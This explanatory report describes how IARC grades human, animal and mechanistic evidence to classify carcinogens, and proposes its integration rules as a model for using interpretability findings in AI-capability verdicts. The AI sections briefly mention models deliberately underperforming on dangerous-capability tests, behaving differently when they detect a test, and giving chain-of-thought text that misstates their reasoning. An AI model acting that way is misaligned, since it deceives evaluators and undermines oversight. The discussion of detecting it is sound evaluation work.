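# IARC's integration of mechanistic evidence as a model for using interpretability findings in AI capability verdicts

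## What a cancer-hazard verdict and an AI-capability verdict have in common

### IARC and its Monographs

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is the cancer agency of the World Health Organization. It is best known for the *IARC Monographs*, a series of reviews in which panels of scientists read the published research on a suspected cause of cancer and judge how strong the evidence is that it can cause cancer in people. IARC calls whatever is under review an "agent", a term that covers chemicals, viruses, radiation, habits such as smoking, and occupations such as painting.

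Soon after its founding, IARC began to receive frequent requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. In 1971 its Governing Council resolved that the agency should publish monographs on them, according to the Preamble, which sets out the programme's rules (IARC, 2019). IARC panels have since evaluated more than 1000 agents.

A separate panel, the Working Group, writes each volume. IARC picks members for their expertise, generally people who have published on the agent or on how it might cause cancer, and excludes anyone with a conflict of interest. Someone with a conflict whose knowledge the group needs can attend as an Invited Specialist, who joins the discussion and helps describe how people are exposed to the agent but has no part in the verdict. IARC staff may only explain the rules during the evaluation. The members meet for about eight days, first in subgroups by field and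 then all together, and aim for consensus. The Spanish news agency Europa Press (2026) reported in *La OMS considera que fumar cannabis es probablemente cancerígeno* that the panel for the November 2026 meeting on cannabis smoking had 20 experts from 10 countries, one of them an Invited Specialist.

The members grade three streams of evidence separately before combining them. Studies of cancer in humans compare how often the disease occurs in people with more and less exposure to the agent. In studies of cancer in experimental animals, researchers deliberately expose the animals to the agent and look for tumours. Mechanistic evidence concerns how the agent acts in the body, for instance whether it damages DNA or causes chronic inflammation. These are two of the ten "key characteristics" IARC uses to sort such findings. Mechanistic evidence has played a growing part in the verdicts since 1991.

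IARC places every agent it evaluates in one of four groups. In July 2026, its online database listed 135 agents in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which is the firmest verdict. Group 2A, for agents that are "probably carcinogenic", had 98 entries. Weaker cases go into Group 2B, where the label is only "possibly carcinogenic", and that group had 329. The other 498 were in Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans", mostly because the evidence on them did not meet the conditions for any other group. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for the first three groups in October. Since then, IARC has evaluated cannabis smoking for the first time and added it to Group 2A, so that group should now have 99 agents.

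None of the four groups means that an agent is safe. The number of agents in each group also does not show how common carcinogens are overall, because IARC selects agents that people may be exposed to and that researchers have already studied.

### Hazard and risk

In 2019 IARC changed the title of its Monographs series from the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards". IARC defines a cancer hazard as an agent that is capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure to that agent.

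IARC classifies automotive gasoline in Group 1 because it causes bladder cancer and a form of leukaemia in adults. A mechanic who breathes the vapour every working day and a driver who fills a tank once a week face the same hazard, but their risks may differ greatly. The Group 1 verdict covers only the hazard. IARC identifies hazards even when the risk appears low, because a low exposure may affect very many people and because exposure in many populations is unknown. It expects a verdict to prompt someone to act, or at least to estimate the risk, but it gives no advice on regulation and leaves the choice to governments and other bodies.

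### Capability verdicts on AI models

An AI-capability verdict is a judgement on whether a model can do something dangerous. It usually refers to a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer, a regulator or an agreement requires action. For example, a developer might state that only vetted customers may use a model once it can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

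An AI-capability verdict is closer to a hazard verdict than to a risk estimate. IARC asks what an agent can do under some conditions, and the evaluator of a model asks much the same. Neither verdict settles how much harm will follow. For gasoline that depends on the dose, and for a model it depends on who gets access, what they want and which safeguards are in place. But crossing a capability threshold triggers a consequence set in advance, whereas an IARC Working Group can put an agent in Group 1 without deciding what anyone must do about it. An evaluator may therefore feel a pressure that IARC's rules are meant to keep away from the Working Group.

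Evaluators mostly rely on behavioural tests. They give the model a task, or a harmless stand-in for it, and record what the model does. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made to get the model's best performance. Evaluators can reword the prompt, provide tools such as a command line, allow many attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed after a week of elicitation, so readers need to know how much was done before they can interpret a failure.

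Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, and it can leave out or misstate what led to the answer. It therefore counts as behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from what a model outputs or does, rather than as direct evidence of the model's inner workings.

A language model consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and normally stay the same between uses. When a user enters a prompt, the computer combines the text with the weights in many successive steps. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input. Anyone who has the weights can record all the activations, but interpreting them is much harder because developers specify the training procedure but not what the model learns from it.

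*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines the field as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave in a given way, which goes further than watching its outputs. In some early work, researchers inspected single neurons in networks that process text and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Others trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to see whether they could recover properties such as sentence length. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers still have to think carefully about what follows from finding information in a network. This matters for any verdict because a model may carry information without using it.

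Researchers can also alter the weights or activations and see how the output changes. Both kinds of work produce internal evidence. Barez and colleagues call this "mechanistic evidence", which is also IARC's term for findings about DNA and cells. The shared term does not justify comparing the two.

### When the direct evidence is poor

The most direct evidence that an agent causes cancer in people comes from studies of humans, and it is often hard to get. Researchers are not allowed to give volunteers a suspected carcinogen as an experiment, so they have to observe people who have already been exposed, which produces messier evidence.

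Pasqual and colleagues describe how the Working Group assessed the evidence linking gasoline to acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common cancer in children. The Group 1 verdict on gasoline rests on cancers in adults, and the link to this childhood cancer is a separate, weaker finding. In several studies, researchers asked parents about past contact with gasoline and found more leukaemia where parents reported contact. But the parents of a sick child may remember past contact differently from other parents. A second set of studies avoided this problem by using addresses, and those pointed to more leukaemia among children who lived within 150 metres of a service station. However, most of them counted all childhood leukaemias together rather than this type alone. The Working Group graded the human evidence for this cancer "limited", IARC's term for a credible association that chance, bias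 or some other cause might still explain.

Sometimes the human evidence is even weaker. In June 2026 a Working Group evaluated three phthalates, which manufacturers add to PVC to make it flexible. The evidence for cancer in humans was inadequate for all three, as IARC (2026) reported in its July newsletter, but the panel still put each of them in Group 2B. For dibutyl phthalate, even the animal evidence was only limited, so under IARC's rules the strong mechanistic evidence moved it from Group 3 to Group 2B. The cannabis panel had slightly stronger human evidence, which was limited and concerned a type of testicular tumour. It also found strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people and from experimental systems, and it chose Group 2A.

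AI evaluators face a similar gap. The most direct evidence that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon would be a finished weapon, and nobody may run that test either. So evaluators use stand-ins such as exam questions, harmless laboratory tasks and simulated networks. These can be too easy or too hard, elicitation differs from team to team, and a model might perform below its ability, on purpose or because it detects signs of a test. Meanwhile, the developer has a release date and must decide whether the model crosses a capability threshold. Delaying the verdict has consequences in both fields. People go on breathing the suspected carcinogen, or a developer has to choose between releasing a model that nobody has cleared and holding back one that may be harmless.

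Evaluators can rerun the same model the next day, and a thousand times if the budget allows, whereas a study of cancer in people may need decades of follow-up. Repetition deals with chance but does little about bias, because a model that fails for the same hidden reason will keep failing however often it is run.

### Two teams and one model

Suppose a developer has adopted the threshold about company networks. Two expert teams test the same model on the same simulated network, with forty attempts each. The first team spends two weeks building tools for the model, which then achieves a complete break-in on three attempts. The second team is just as experienced and uses its own tools, but gets no complete break-ins. A third team, which has access to the weights, records the activations during both sets of runs and reports what it found.

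A single success often shows that the model can do the task, so a success should normally weigh more than a failure. But the first team's success may overstate the model's ability. The team's tools may have done the hardest step, or the simulated network may resemble a training exercise whose solution is on the web, and the model may have memorized that solution. The second team's failures are just as hard to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task with that team's tools, the team may have missed a prompt that would have worked, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

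The third team might have a probe that reliably distinguished honest effort from deliberate underperformance on other tasks. If the probe indicated deliberate underperformance throughout the second team's runs, that would be a reason to discount the forty failures and so raise the verdict. If the team instead found that activations during the three successes closely matched those the model produces when it recites a published solution, that would be a reason to lower the verdict, or at least to repeat the test on a network that nobody has written about. The readings could also be too unclear to change the verdict.

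Whatever the third team reports, it has not seen the model break into anything. It is like a toxicologist who finds that a chemical damages DNA in human cells, which gives some reason to expect cancer but is not an observation of a tumour. When an IARC Working Group has a worrying study in humans, a reassuring one and a laboratory finding of this sort, it also has rules, written before the dispute arose, on how far the laboratory finding may change the verdict. The question is whether evaluators of AI models could use similar rules, and whether evidence from a model's internals is good enough yet to be included in them.

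One search found no published work that applies IARC's way of combining evidence to findings from inside AI models, but it could have missed a paper that uses other terms. In related work, Barez and colleagues discuss how mechanistic evidence about AI models can be used together with behavioural evaluation, and propose a framework for judging how well supported an interpretability claim is.

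## How IARC combines human, animal and mechanistic evidence

Once the three streams of evidence have been graded, IARC's rules usually determine the verdict. Under the *Preamble* (2019), specialists in each field propose a grade for their own stream, and the whole Working Group revises and adopts the grades. The chair then proposes one of the four groups, guided by a table that matches combinations of grades to groups. Most of the judgement therefore goes into the grades. According to Pasqual and colleagues, IARC has not revised these rules since 2019.

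### Grading each stream

The members give the evidence from studies of cancer in humans one of four grades. The evidence is "sufficient" when cancer is more common among exposed people and the members can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that the real cause is something else that goes along with the exposure, such as heavy smoking among workers in a dusty trade. If the members cannot rule out all three explanations, a credible association is only "limited" evidence. "Inadequate" covers agents that nobody has studied in people, agents with only poor studies, and agents with decent studies that contradict each other.

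The fourth grade, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", is much harder to reach. It requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposures people encounter, consistently find no association, and are precise enough to make one unlikely. Even then, the grade applies only to the cancers, populations and exposure levels studied, and IARC adds that nobody can ever rule out a very small risk.

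The members grade the evidence for each type of cancer separately and use the strongest grade in the overall verdict. They could therefore place gasoline in Group 1 even though the evidence on childhood leukaemia was limited.

The grades for evidence from experimental animals have the same names but more concrete conditions. Sufficient evidence normally means an increase in malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if both sexes develop the tumours. In exceptional cases, a study in a single sex can be enough, for instance if the tumours are of an unusual type or appear unusually early. The evidence is limited if it comes from a single experiment that does not meet these conditions, or if the agent produces only benign tumours. The grade "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" requires that researchers tested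 both sexes of at least two species and found no effect.

For animal evidence, only the distinction between sufficient evidence and everything below it affects the verdict. An Advisory Group of 21 scientists, which met in November 2018 to recommend changes to the rules, discussed whether to drop the finer distinctions. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) explains that the group kept them because they give readers more information about the evidence.

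IARC gives mechanistic evidence one of three grades. The evidence is "strong" when results from several different experimental systems agree and the overall findings are coherent. This usually means a substantial number of studies covering a range of relevant effects in at least one mammalian species. Experiments that reduce tumours by blocking a key step in the mechanism add support. Predictions from chemical structure and tests in cells from non-human mammals can back up a finding but are not usually enough on their own. The evidence is "limited" if it is suggestive but covers a narrow range of experiments or contains unexplained inconsistencies.

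The lowest grade for mechanistic evidence is "inadequate", which applies if there are few data, the studies have doubtful designs, or the results are negative. There is no mechanistic grade for evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity, so a thorough set of experiments with negative results gets the same grade as no experiments.

### What strong mechanistic evidence can show

"Strong" describes how good the evidence is, not how powerful the agent is. The Working Group must also state what the evidence shows, and the rules allow three possibilities.

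One kind of mechanistic evidence is that the agent acts in the same way as a class of agents, at least one of which IARC has already found carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic. IARC can group agents by similar chemical structure, or by similar biological effects even if the chemicals themselves are dissimilar.

Mechanistic studies can also show that an agent has key characteristics of carcinogens, the ten properties that known human carcinogens commonly show. How much this evidence counts toward the verdict depends on its source. Evidence from exposed humans counts most, for example DNA damage in the blood cells of workers who handle a chemical. Evidence from human cells or tissues in the laboratory comes next, followed by evidence from other experimental systems, mainly animals and animal cells.

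The members may also find strong evidence that the mechanism by which an agent causes tumours in animals does not operate in humans. IARC has published criteria for judging this for certain tumours of the thyroid, kidney and bladder in rodents. The finding normally does not apply to an agent if there is also strong evidence that it has key characteristics.

### The integration table

The table below restates IARC's integration table in words. The last column gives the evidence each verdict is based on, as listed in *The IARC Monographs* (Samet, Chiu and colleagues, 2019). Samet chaired the Advisory Group, and several of his co-authors worked at IARC.

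| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Group | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | 1 | Humans |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics in exposed humans | 1 | Animals and mechanism |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics in human cells or experimental systems; or limited; or inadequate | 2A | Humans and animals |
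| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics in human cells or tissues | 2A | Animals and mechanism |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, from any source | 2A | Humans and mechanism |
| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong: class membership | 2A | Mechanism |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B | Humans |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics in experimental systems; or limited; or inadequate | 2B | Animals |
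| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, from any source | 2B | Mechanism |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong: animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B | Humans and mechanism |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3 | Mechanism |
| Any other combination | | | 3 | |

IARC places an agent in Group 1 if there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in humans. The agent would stay there even if studies showed conclusively that the mechanism by which it causes cancer in rats is absent in people.

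Without sufficient human evidence, an agent can reach Group 1 only if there is sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence of key characteristics in exposed humans. Suppose a chemical damages DNA in exposed workers, but nobody has studied cancer in those workers and the animal evidence is limited. The chemical belongs in Group 2B. If one more animal study then raises the animal grade to sufficient, the Working Group may move the chemical directly to Group 1, skipping Group 2A.

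Group 2A generally requires support from two streams of evidence, at least one of which must involve exposed humans or human cells. Limited evidence of cancer in humans meets this human requirement, as it did for cannabis smoking. Group 2B requires only one stream, which can be mechanistic, as it was for dibutyl phthalate.

Group 2A normally requires two streams of evidence, but class membership is enough by itself. An agent that nobody has tested for cancer can therefore be classified above one that damages DNA in exposed workers. This is presumably because class membership brings in the evidence of cancer from other members of the class, whereas a key characteristic is weaker evidence that the damage leads to cancer.

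Mechanistic evidence has the widest influence when the human evidence is inadequate and the animal evidence sufficient. The same tumours in the same rats can then lead to any of the four groups:

- Group 1, if there is strong evidence of key characteristics in exposed humans.
- Group 2A, if that evidence comes from human cells or tissues, or if the agent belongs to a class with known or probable carcinogens.
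- Group 2B, if the strong evidence comes only from experimental systems, or if the mechanistic evidence is limited or inadequate.
- Group 3, if there is strong evidence that the mechanism does not operate in humans.

### Why lowering a verdict is harder

When the Working Group finds that an animal mechanism does not operate in humans, it sets aside only the tumours that the mechanism explains. Suppose a chemical causes kidney tumours in rats through a mechanism that people lack, and also causes liver tumours for unknown reasons. The Working Group sets the kidney tumours aside and decides whether the liver tumours are sufficient evidence on their own. If they are, the verdict stands. If they are not, the chemical falls from 2B to 3, or from 2A to 2B when there is also limited evidence in humans. Under the table, this finding can lower a verdict by one group, whereas strong mechanistic evidence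 from exposed humans can raise a verdict by two.

Group 3 is the lowest classification, but an agent in it may still cause cancer. IARC explains that this group often means that nobody knows whether the agent causes cancer and that there are large gaps in the research. Until 2019 there was a Group 4, for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". The Advisory Group recommended merging it into Group 3, partly because the public misunderstood it. IARC reviews agents only when there is some reason to suspect them, so there are almost always some data suggesting a hazard.

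The Advisory Group wanted future panels to keep the phrase "probably not carcinogenic to humans" as a comment, where the evidence justified it. IARC adopted more cautious wording. A Working Group may now add a sentence describing an agent in Group 3 as "well-studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity". To do so, it needs evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity in animals, as well as either the same kind of evidence in humans or strong negative mechanistic evidence from tests relevant to human cancer.

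A developer that hopes to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability wants a kind of verdict that IARC no longer gives. If evaluators copied IARC's table unchanged, evidence from inside a model could raise a verdict in several ways but do little to clear the model.

### Exceptions and disagreements

After considering all the relevant findings, the Working Group may exceptionally choose a different group from the one that a strict reading of the table would give, provided that it explains why. IARC does not list permitted reasons or restrict the direction of the change. The wording of the rules also leaves some room for judgment. Group 1 applies "whenever" there is sufficient evidence in humans, but it only "may" apply when the case rests on animal and mechanistic evidence, and Groups 2A and 2B "generally" apply when their conditions are met.

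IARC defines consensus as broad agreement, not unanimity, and the chair may poll the members if it is unclear whether they agree. When members interpret the science in substantially different ways, the verdict follows the consensus view. The published volume may then summarize the other interpretations, with the reasons for each and how much support it had. IARC does not release the drafts because it believes they would give an incomplete and perhaps misleading picture of the consensus. Since the summary is optional, readers may be unable to tell a unanimous verdict from a close one.

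The volume must still include a rationale that sets out the Working Group's main lines of argument, its grade for each stream and the pivotal body of evidence. An outsider can then at least check whether the verdict follows from the grades.

### How the rules developed

For most of IARC's history, Working Groups considered mechanistic evidence only after the human and animal evidence. Since 1982, according to Samet and colleagues, they have been able to raise a verdict based on short-term tests for genetic damage. *Health effects research and regulation of diesel exhaust*, a historical review, describes the early use of mechanistic data as ad hoc and mainly for raising verdicts. In 1991 a group of experts proposed criteria for raising or lowering verdicts. IARC revised the Preamble in 2006 but kept a two-step procedure.

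Jon Williamson, a philosopher at the University of Kent and a member of the 2018 Advisory Group, describes how this worked in *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* (2019). The Working Group first combined the human and animal grades into a preliminary verdict. It then rated the mechanistic evidence as weak, moderate or strong and asked whether the mechanism was likely to operate in humans. If so, the members could raise the preliminary verdict. If there was evidence that the mechanism did not operate in humans, they could lower the verdict, as IARC did with *d*-limonene, which causes kidney tumours in rats.

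In March 2018 a Working Group applied the procedure to styrene and styrene-7,8-oxide. The animal evidence was sufficient for both, but the human evidence was limited for styrene and inadequate for the oxide, so the preliminary verdicts were 2A for styrene and 2B for the oxide. However, the body converts styrene into the oxide, and the mechanistic evidence suggested that styrene could cause cancer only by this route. If so, the oxide must be at least as suspect as styrene, yet the preliminary verdicts ranked it lower. The group then raised the oxide to 2A because of strong mechanistic evidence, which removed the contradiction. Williamson points out that this was luck, since the rules did not require the members to compare the two chemicals.

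The 2019 table has no row for this situation either. But the rules let a Working Group consider important evidence outside the ten key characteristics, and Williamson argues that this provision is broad enough to cover a link like the one between styrene and its oxide.

Since 2019 the Working Group has considered all three streams together, with mechanistic evidence counted as an independent stream. The Advisory Group supported the change because researchers were running fewer conventional cancer studies in animals and more studies of mechanisms, and because newer agents might not have useful human studies yet. It also expected most of the evidence for some agents to be mechanistic.

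The 2019 revision changed IARC's procedure more than it changed the possible verdicts. IARC's *Preamble* (2015), the last update of the 2006 version, already allowed a Working Group to put an agent in Group 2B solely on strong mechanistic evidence. It also allowed Group 1, as an exception, for agents with sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence of a relevant mechanism in exposed humans. Williamson writes that mechanistic evidence alone could not put an agent above Group 3 under the old rules, but this is based on IARC's 2018 summary charts, which were stricter than the full text. The 2019 revision turned the *Preamble*'s two provisions into ordinary rows of a table. The Advisory Group noted that its changes to the role of mechanistic evidence reflected what recent Working Groups were already doing.

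The new rules are stricter in one respect. Under the old rules, limited evidence in humans could occasionally put an agent in Group 2A without other support, but on its own it now leads only to Group 2B. Earlier verdicts stand until IARC reviews the agent again, so Group 2A still includes agents that might not qualify today.

### Objections to the scheme

A common objection is that the groups ignore potency, the amount of an agent needed to cause cancer. In *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*, Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2022) point out that the potencies of substances classified as carcinogens vary by a factor of ten million. They argue that whether a chemical causes cancer depends on the dose, route, duration and species, so a label that omits these is misleading. One of the ten authors worked for the pesticide manufacturer Syngenta, five were consultants, and four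 held university posts. Before the last revision, the American Chemistry Council (2018), the trade association of US chemical manufacturers, similarly asked IARC to recognize that a cancer hazard can be specific to a route and a dose.

Doe and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no label with a grid that sorts chemicals by how they act and how potent they are. A chemical can act by causing mutations directly, by affecting another stage of cancer development, or by poisoning tissue, which then has to regrow. For chemicals that people swallow, potency is high if the effect begins below 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, and low if it begins above 100. Aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes mutations at very low doses, goes into category A, which calls for the strictest controls. A low-potency chemical that causes tumours only by poisoning tissue goes into category C.

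IARC defends itself by distinguishing hazard from risk. Its panels do not extrapolate from the doses in a study to lower ones, or from animals to people. This defence is reasonable within limits. Much of the complaint from Doe and colleagues concerns European law, which restricts substances labelled "carcinogen" without any estimate of risk, and IARC does not write that law. Their grid also leaves out the strength of the evidence, which IARC's groups express, so the two schemes could be used together. The objection has more force for AI models. A capability threshold is defined by how much a model can do, so evaluators have to judge the amount themselves.

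A second complaint is that IARC demands far more evidence to clear an agent than to call it carcinogenic. Schachtman (2026) makes this argument in *IARC's Precautionary Science*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a US group that campaigns for free enterprise. He is a lawyer who has long represented companies in court, and a director of the Center for Truth in Science. He describes the standards correctly. Two animal studies can be enough for 2B, whereas a Working Group needs a large and consistent body of evidence before it may even add the reassuring sentence.

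The Advisory Group replies that the two tasks differ in difficulty. To show from human studies that an agent is harmless, researchers would have to cover every susceptible population, every circumstance of exposure and every type of cancer, which the group considered nearly impossible. This explains why firm findings of safety are rare, but how much evidence should be enough for suspicion depends on how the harm of missing a carcinogen compares with the harm of suspecting a harmless agent. Schachtman has a point when he calls precautionary conclusions policy choices. But his further claim, that IARC systematically overstates hazards, does not follow from the asymmetry alone, because an agent that researchers cannot show to be harmless goes into Group 3, which does not classify it as a hazard.

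He also objects to the word "probably", which he says can reflect certainty far below "more likely than not". IARC states in its rules that "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning and that "probably" only means stronger evidence than "possibly". The Advisory Group looked for replacements but found none that it liked, because other agencies use their terms with different criteria and new terms could be hard to translate. Readers who have never seen the rules will still take "probably" in its everyday sense.

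The objection about discretion is harder to settle. Schachtman argues that Working Groups often lack transparent criteria for choosing and weighing studies, and that IARC requires neither preregistered protocols nor structured tools for assessing bias. He also objects that members deliberate in private and that nobody outside reviews the result. The written rules for choosing studies are better than he suggests, since IARC has to document its search terms and the Working Group has to record its reasons for excluding a study. But he is largely right about the weighing, because members decide for themselves what counts as "reasonable confidence" or a "coherent" set of findings.

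The Advisory Group defended this freedom. It argued that observational studies of people each have their own peculiarities, and that a standard checklist would get in the way of a careful reading. It asked members to write out their reasons instead. Samet and colleagues add that someone with no connection to a study drafts or reviews its summary, which the subgroup and then the whole panel examine. They helped write the rules they describe, and one of them declared that he had been an expert witness for a plaintiff in a talcum powder lawsuit. An earlier commentary from 2015, which shares the title *IARC Monographs* with the series, found the criticisms of the time unconvincing and noted that some scientists' disagreement with a verdict does not prove that the process has failed.

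A direct test would be to give two independent panels the same studies and compare their grades. That would be expensive for IARC, which would have to convene a second panel of specialists. It should be easier for AI evaluators, who could have two teams independently grade the same transcripts and recorded activations.

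## The key characteristics of carcinogens and how well they predict

Two panels could agree on every grade and both be wrong. For example, both might treat a certain kind of cell damage as a sign that a chemical causes cancer, even though chemicals that do not cause cancer produce the same damage just as often. In the mechanistic stream, members mostly look for the ten key characteristics, so the value of that stream depends on how well these characteristics distinguish agents that cause cancer from agents that do not.

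### How IARC drew up the list

*Key Characteristics of Carcinogens as a Basis for Organizing Data on Mechanisms* (Smith, Guyton and colleagues, 2015) traces the list to a review of all the agents then in Group 1, more than 100 of them. About half had last been reviewed over 25 years earlier, before mechanistic studies played much part in the verdicts. The reviewers had no widely accepted method for finding and summarizing mechanistic studies. They also noticed that many of the agents shared certain properties.

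IARC then held a two-part workshop in Lyon in April and November 2012, according to *Analysis of key characteristics of human carcinogens* by Krewski, Al-Zoughool and colleagues. In April the experts listed 24 mechanistic end-points (things a study measures, such as breaks in DNA strands), each with several subcategories. They found 24 too many for sorting the literature, so in November they merged them into ten. According to Smith and colleagues, the experts concluded only that known human carcinogens commonly show one or more of the ten.

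The table explains each characteristic. Its examples come from Smith and colleagues, except for PFOA, an industrial chemical, which is from Smith's later review, *The key characteristics concept* (2025).

| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is electrophilic, or becomes so in the body | The agent seeks electrons and bonds to DNA or proteins | Ethylene oxide; aflatoxins, once the body has converted them |
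| 2. Is genotoxic | It damages DNA or causes mutations | Formaldehyde |
| 3. Alters DNA repair or causes genomic instability | Cells no longer copy or mend their DNA accurately | Cadmium |
| 4. Induces epigenetic alterations | It changes which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence | PFOA |
| 5. Induces oxidative stress | Reactive forms of oxygen build up faster than cells can remove them | Radiation, asbestos |
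| 6. Induces chronic inflammation | It keeps a tissue inflamed for a long time | *Helicobacter pylori*, silica |
| 7. Is immunosuppressive | It weakens the immune system, which then misses abnormal cells | HIV, the drug cyclosporin |
| 8. Modulates receptor-mediated effects | It interferes with the proteins through which cells respond to hormones and other signals | Menopausal hormone therapy, dioxin |
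| 9. Causes immortalization | Cells go on dividing past their normal limit | Human papillomavirus 16 |
| 10. Alters cell proliferation, cell death or nutrient supply | Cells multiply faster, fail to die when they should, or get a better blood supply | Benzene |

The key characteristics describe agents that cause cancer. They differ from the "hallmarks of cancer", which the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg proposed in 2000 to describe cancer cells. Smith and colleagues point out that all tumours show the hallmarks, whatever caused them. Finding a hallmark in a tumour therefore does little to show whether a chemical or a virus was responsible.

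The characteristics are not complete mechanisms either. Each might correspond to one or several events in what toxicologists call an "adverse outcome pathway", a chain of causally linked events that begins when a substance interacts with a molecule in the body and ends in disease. A Working Group can find strong evidence that an agent is genotoxic without knowing what happens between the DNA damage and the tumour. IARC's *Key Characteristics-associated End-points for Evaluating Mechanistic Evidence of Carcinogenic Hazards* (2025) confirms that the rules do not require a Working Group to establish the order of events or their causal links.

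### Benzene and PCBs as worked examples

Smith and colleagues demonstrated the method on benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, and on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals. The literature includes more than 1,800 mechanistic studies for benzene and almost 3,900 for PCBs.

They first searched for studies on each of the ten characteristics and recorded their search terms. They then read titles and abstracts and discarded irrelevant papers, such as those that measured how much of the chemical was present but not its effects. They sorted the remaining studies by characteristic and by test system (exposed people, human cells, live mammals, mammalian cells and other organisms). A study that measured several end-points could go under several characteristics. Finally, they arranged the findings in a diagram of how the effects might lead to cancer.

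For benzene they found evidence of eight characteristics. For PCBs they relied on an earlier Working Group, which had concluded that these chemicals may induce up to seven. The sorting also showed that, as with benzene, the body converts PCBs with few chlorine atoms into products that damage DNA, whereas dioxin-like PCBs act mainly through receptors.

This shows that the method can organise thousands of papers. It also improves on starting from a favourite theory, because reviewers have to look for evidence on all ten characteristics, including those that nobody has proposed for the chemical. But benzene and PCBs were already in Group 1, so the examples could not show whether the method can distinguish a carcinogen from a harmless chemical.

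The counts of eight and seven also depend on how much research there has been. Suppose a harmless chemical goes through 20 independent studies of each of the ten characteristics, and each study has a 5% chance of a false positive. Each characteristic then has about a 64% chance of at least one positive study, so on average the chemical would have positive results for about six of the ten. A Working Group guards against this by requiring consistent results before it grades evidence as strong. Smith and colleagues report that Working Groups found strong evidence of five characteristics for malathion, three for DDT, and two each for diazinon and glyphosate.

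### What the derivation leaves out

In 2012, the experts asked what known carcinogens have in common. To learn whether a shared property predicts carcinogenicity, they would also have had to ask how often noncarcinogens have it.

Suppose that 90% of carcinogens cause oxidative stress, and that a panel initially gives a new chemical a 25% chance of causing cancer, which is odds of 1 to 3. The panel then learns that the chemical causes oxidative stress. If 30% of harmless chemicals also do, the finding is three times as common among carcinogens, and the odds rise to 3 to 3, or 50%. If 90% of harmless chemicals do, the chance stays at 25%. The likelihood ratio is the percentage for carcinogens divided by the percentage for harmless chemicals, and a list drawn up from carcinogens alone supplies only the first percentage.

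Of the key characteristics, oxidative stress has caused the most concern about specificity to cancer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not unique to cancer induction" and also accompanies heart disease, degenerative brain disease and chronic inflammation. Under IARC's rules, Working Groups should interpret evidence of oxidative stress with caution unless there is also evidence of other characteristics, as DeMarini, Gwinn and colleagues (2025) note in *IARC workshop on the key characteristics of carcinogens*.

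The same doubt applies to other items on the list. Since 2015, scientists have drawn up similar lists for substances that disrupt hormones or harm the liver, heart, immune system or reproduction. Smith compared these lists in 2025 and found that four properties recur across types of toxicity: oxidative stress, inflammation, epigenetic changes and effects on receptors. Finding one of these in a chemical may therefore show that it is biologically active, or even toxic, without showing that it causes cancer. Smith adds that some of his colleagues think context matters too much for such comparisons, since oxidative stress may lead to cancer by damaging DNA but harm nerves in some other way. That reply is reasonable when a panel knows the tissue and the dose, but it helps less when the evidence comes from cells in a dish that are close to dying, where Smith himself says oxidative stress may be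 largely irrelevant.

Immortalization is at the other extreme. Smith names it as a characteristic unique to carcinogens, so it ought to be very informative, but panels have hardly been able to use it because few researchers have tested chemicals for it.

### How Working Groups have used the list

Working Groups have used the ten characteristics since 2015. Rusyn and Wright (2024), in *Ten years of using key characteristics of human carcinogens*, reviewed the 19 volumes of the Monographs from 2015 to 2022, which cover 73 agents. They recorded the types of data each Working Group had, its conclusions about each characteristic, and how the mechanistic evidence affected the verdict, then looked for statistical patterns.

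Experiments on live animals, animal cells and human cells did most to persuade panels that an agent had a key characteristic. IARC's integration table gives the most weight to studies of exposed people, but these did less to persuade panels, probably because there were few of them. Guyton, Rusyn and colleagues, who reviewed eight earlier meetings in *Application of the key characteristics of carcinogens in cancer hazard identification* (2018), later noted that most of the agents had few studies of relevant biological markers in exposed people.

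Large automated testing programmes such as ToxCast, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), provided the most informative data when panels concluded that a characteristic was not involved. ToxCast tests many chemicals on cells and isolated molecules under uniform conditions and, unlike most journals, makes negative results as easy to find as positive ones. But a negative result can rule out a characteristic only if the tests would have detected it. Guyton and colleagues found ToxCast useful for assessing effects on receptors but found significant gaps in its coverage of several other characteristics.

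DeMarini and colleagues extend the count to 98 agents in 24 volumes. Panels found strong mechanistic evidence for 48 of them, with an average of three characteristics per agent and a maximum of seven. Genotoxicity was the most common characteristic, found in 63% of the 48. No agent had consistent evidence of immortalization, which is typical of viruses, and the panels did not evaluate any viruses in this period.

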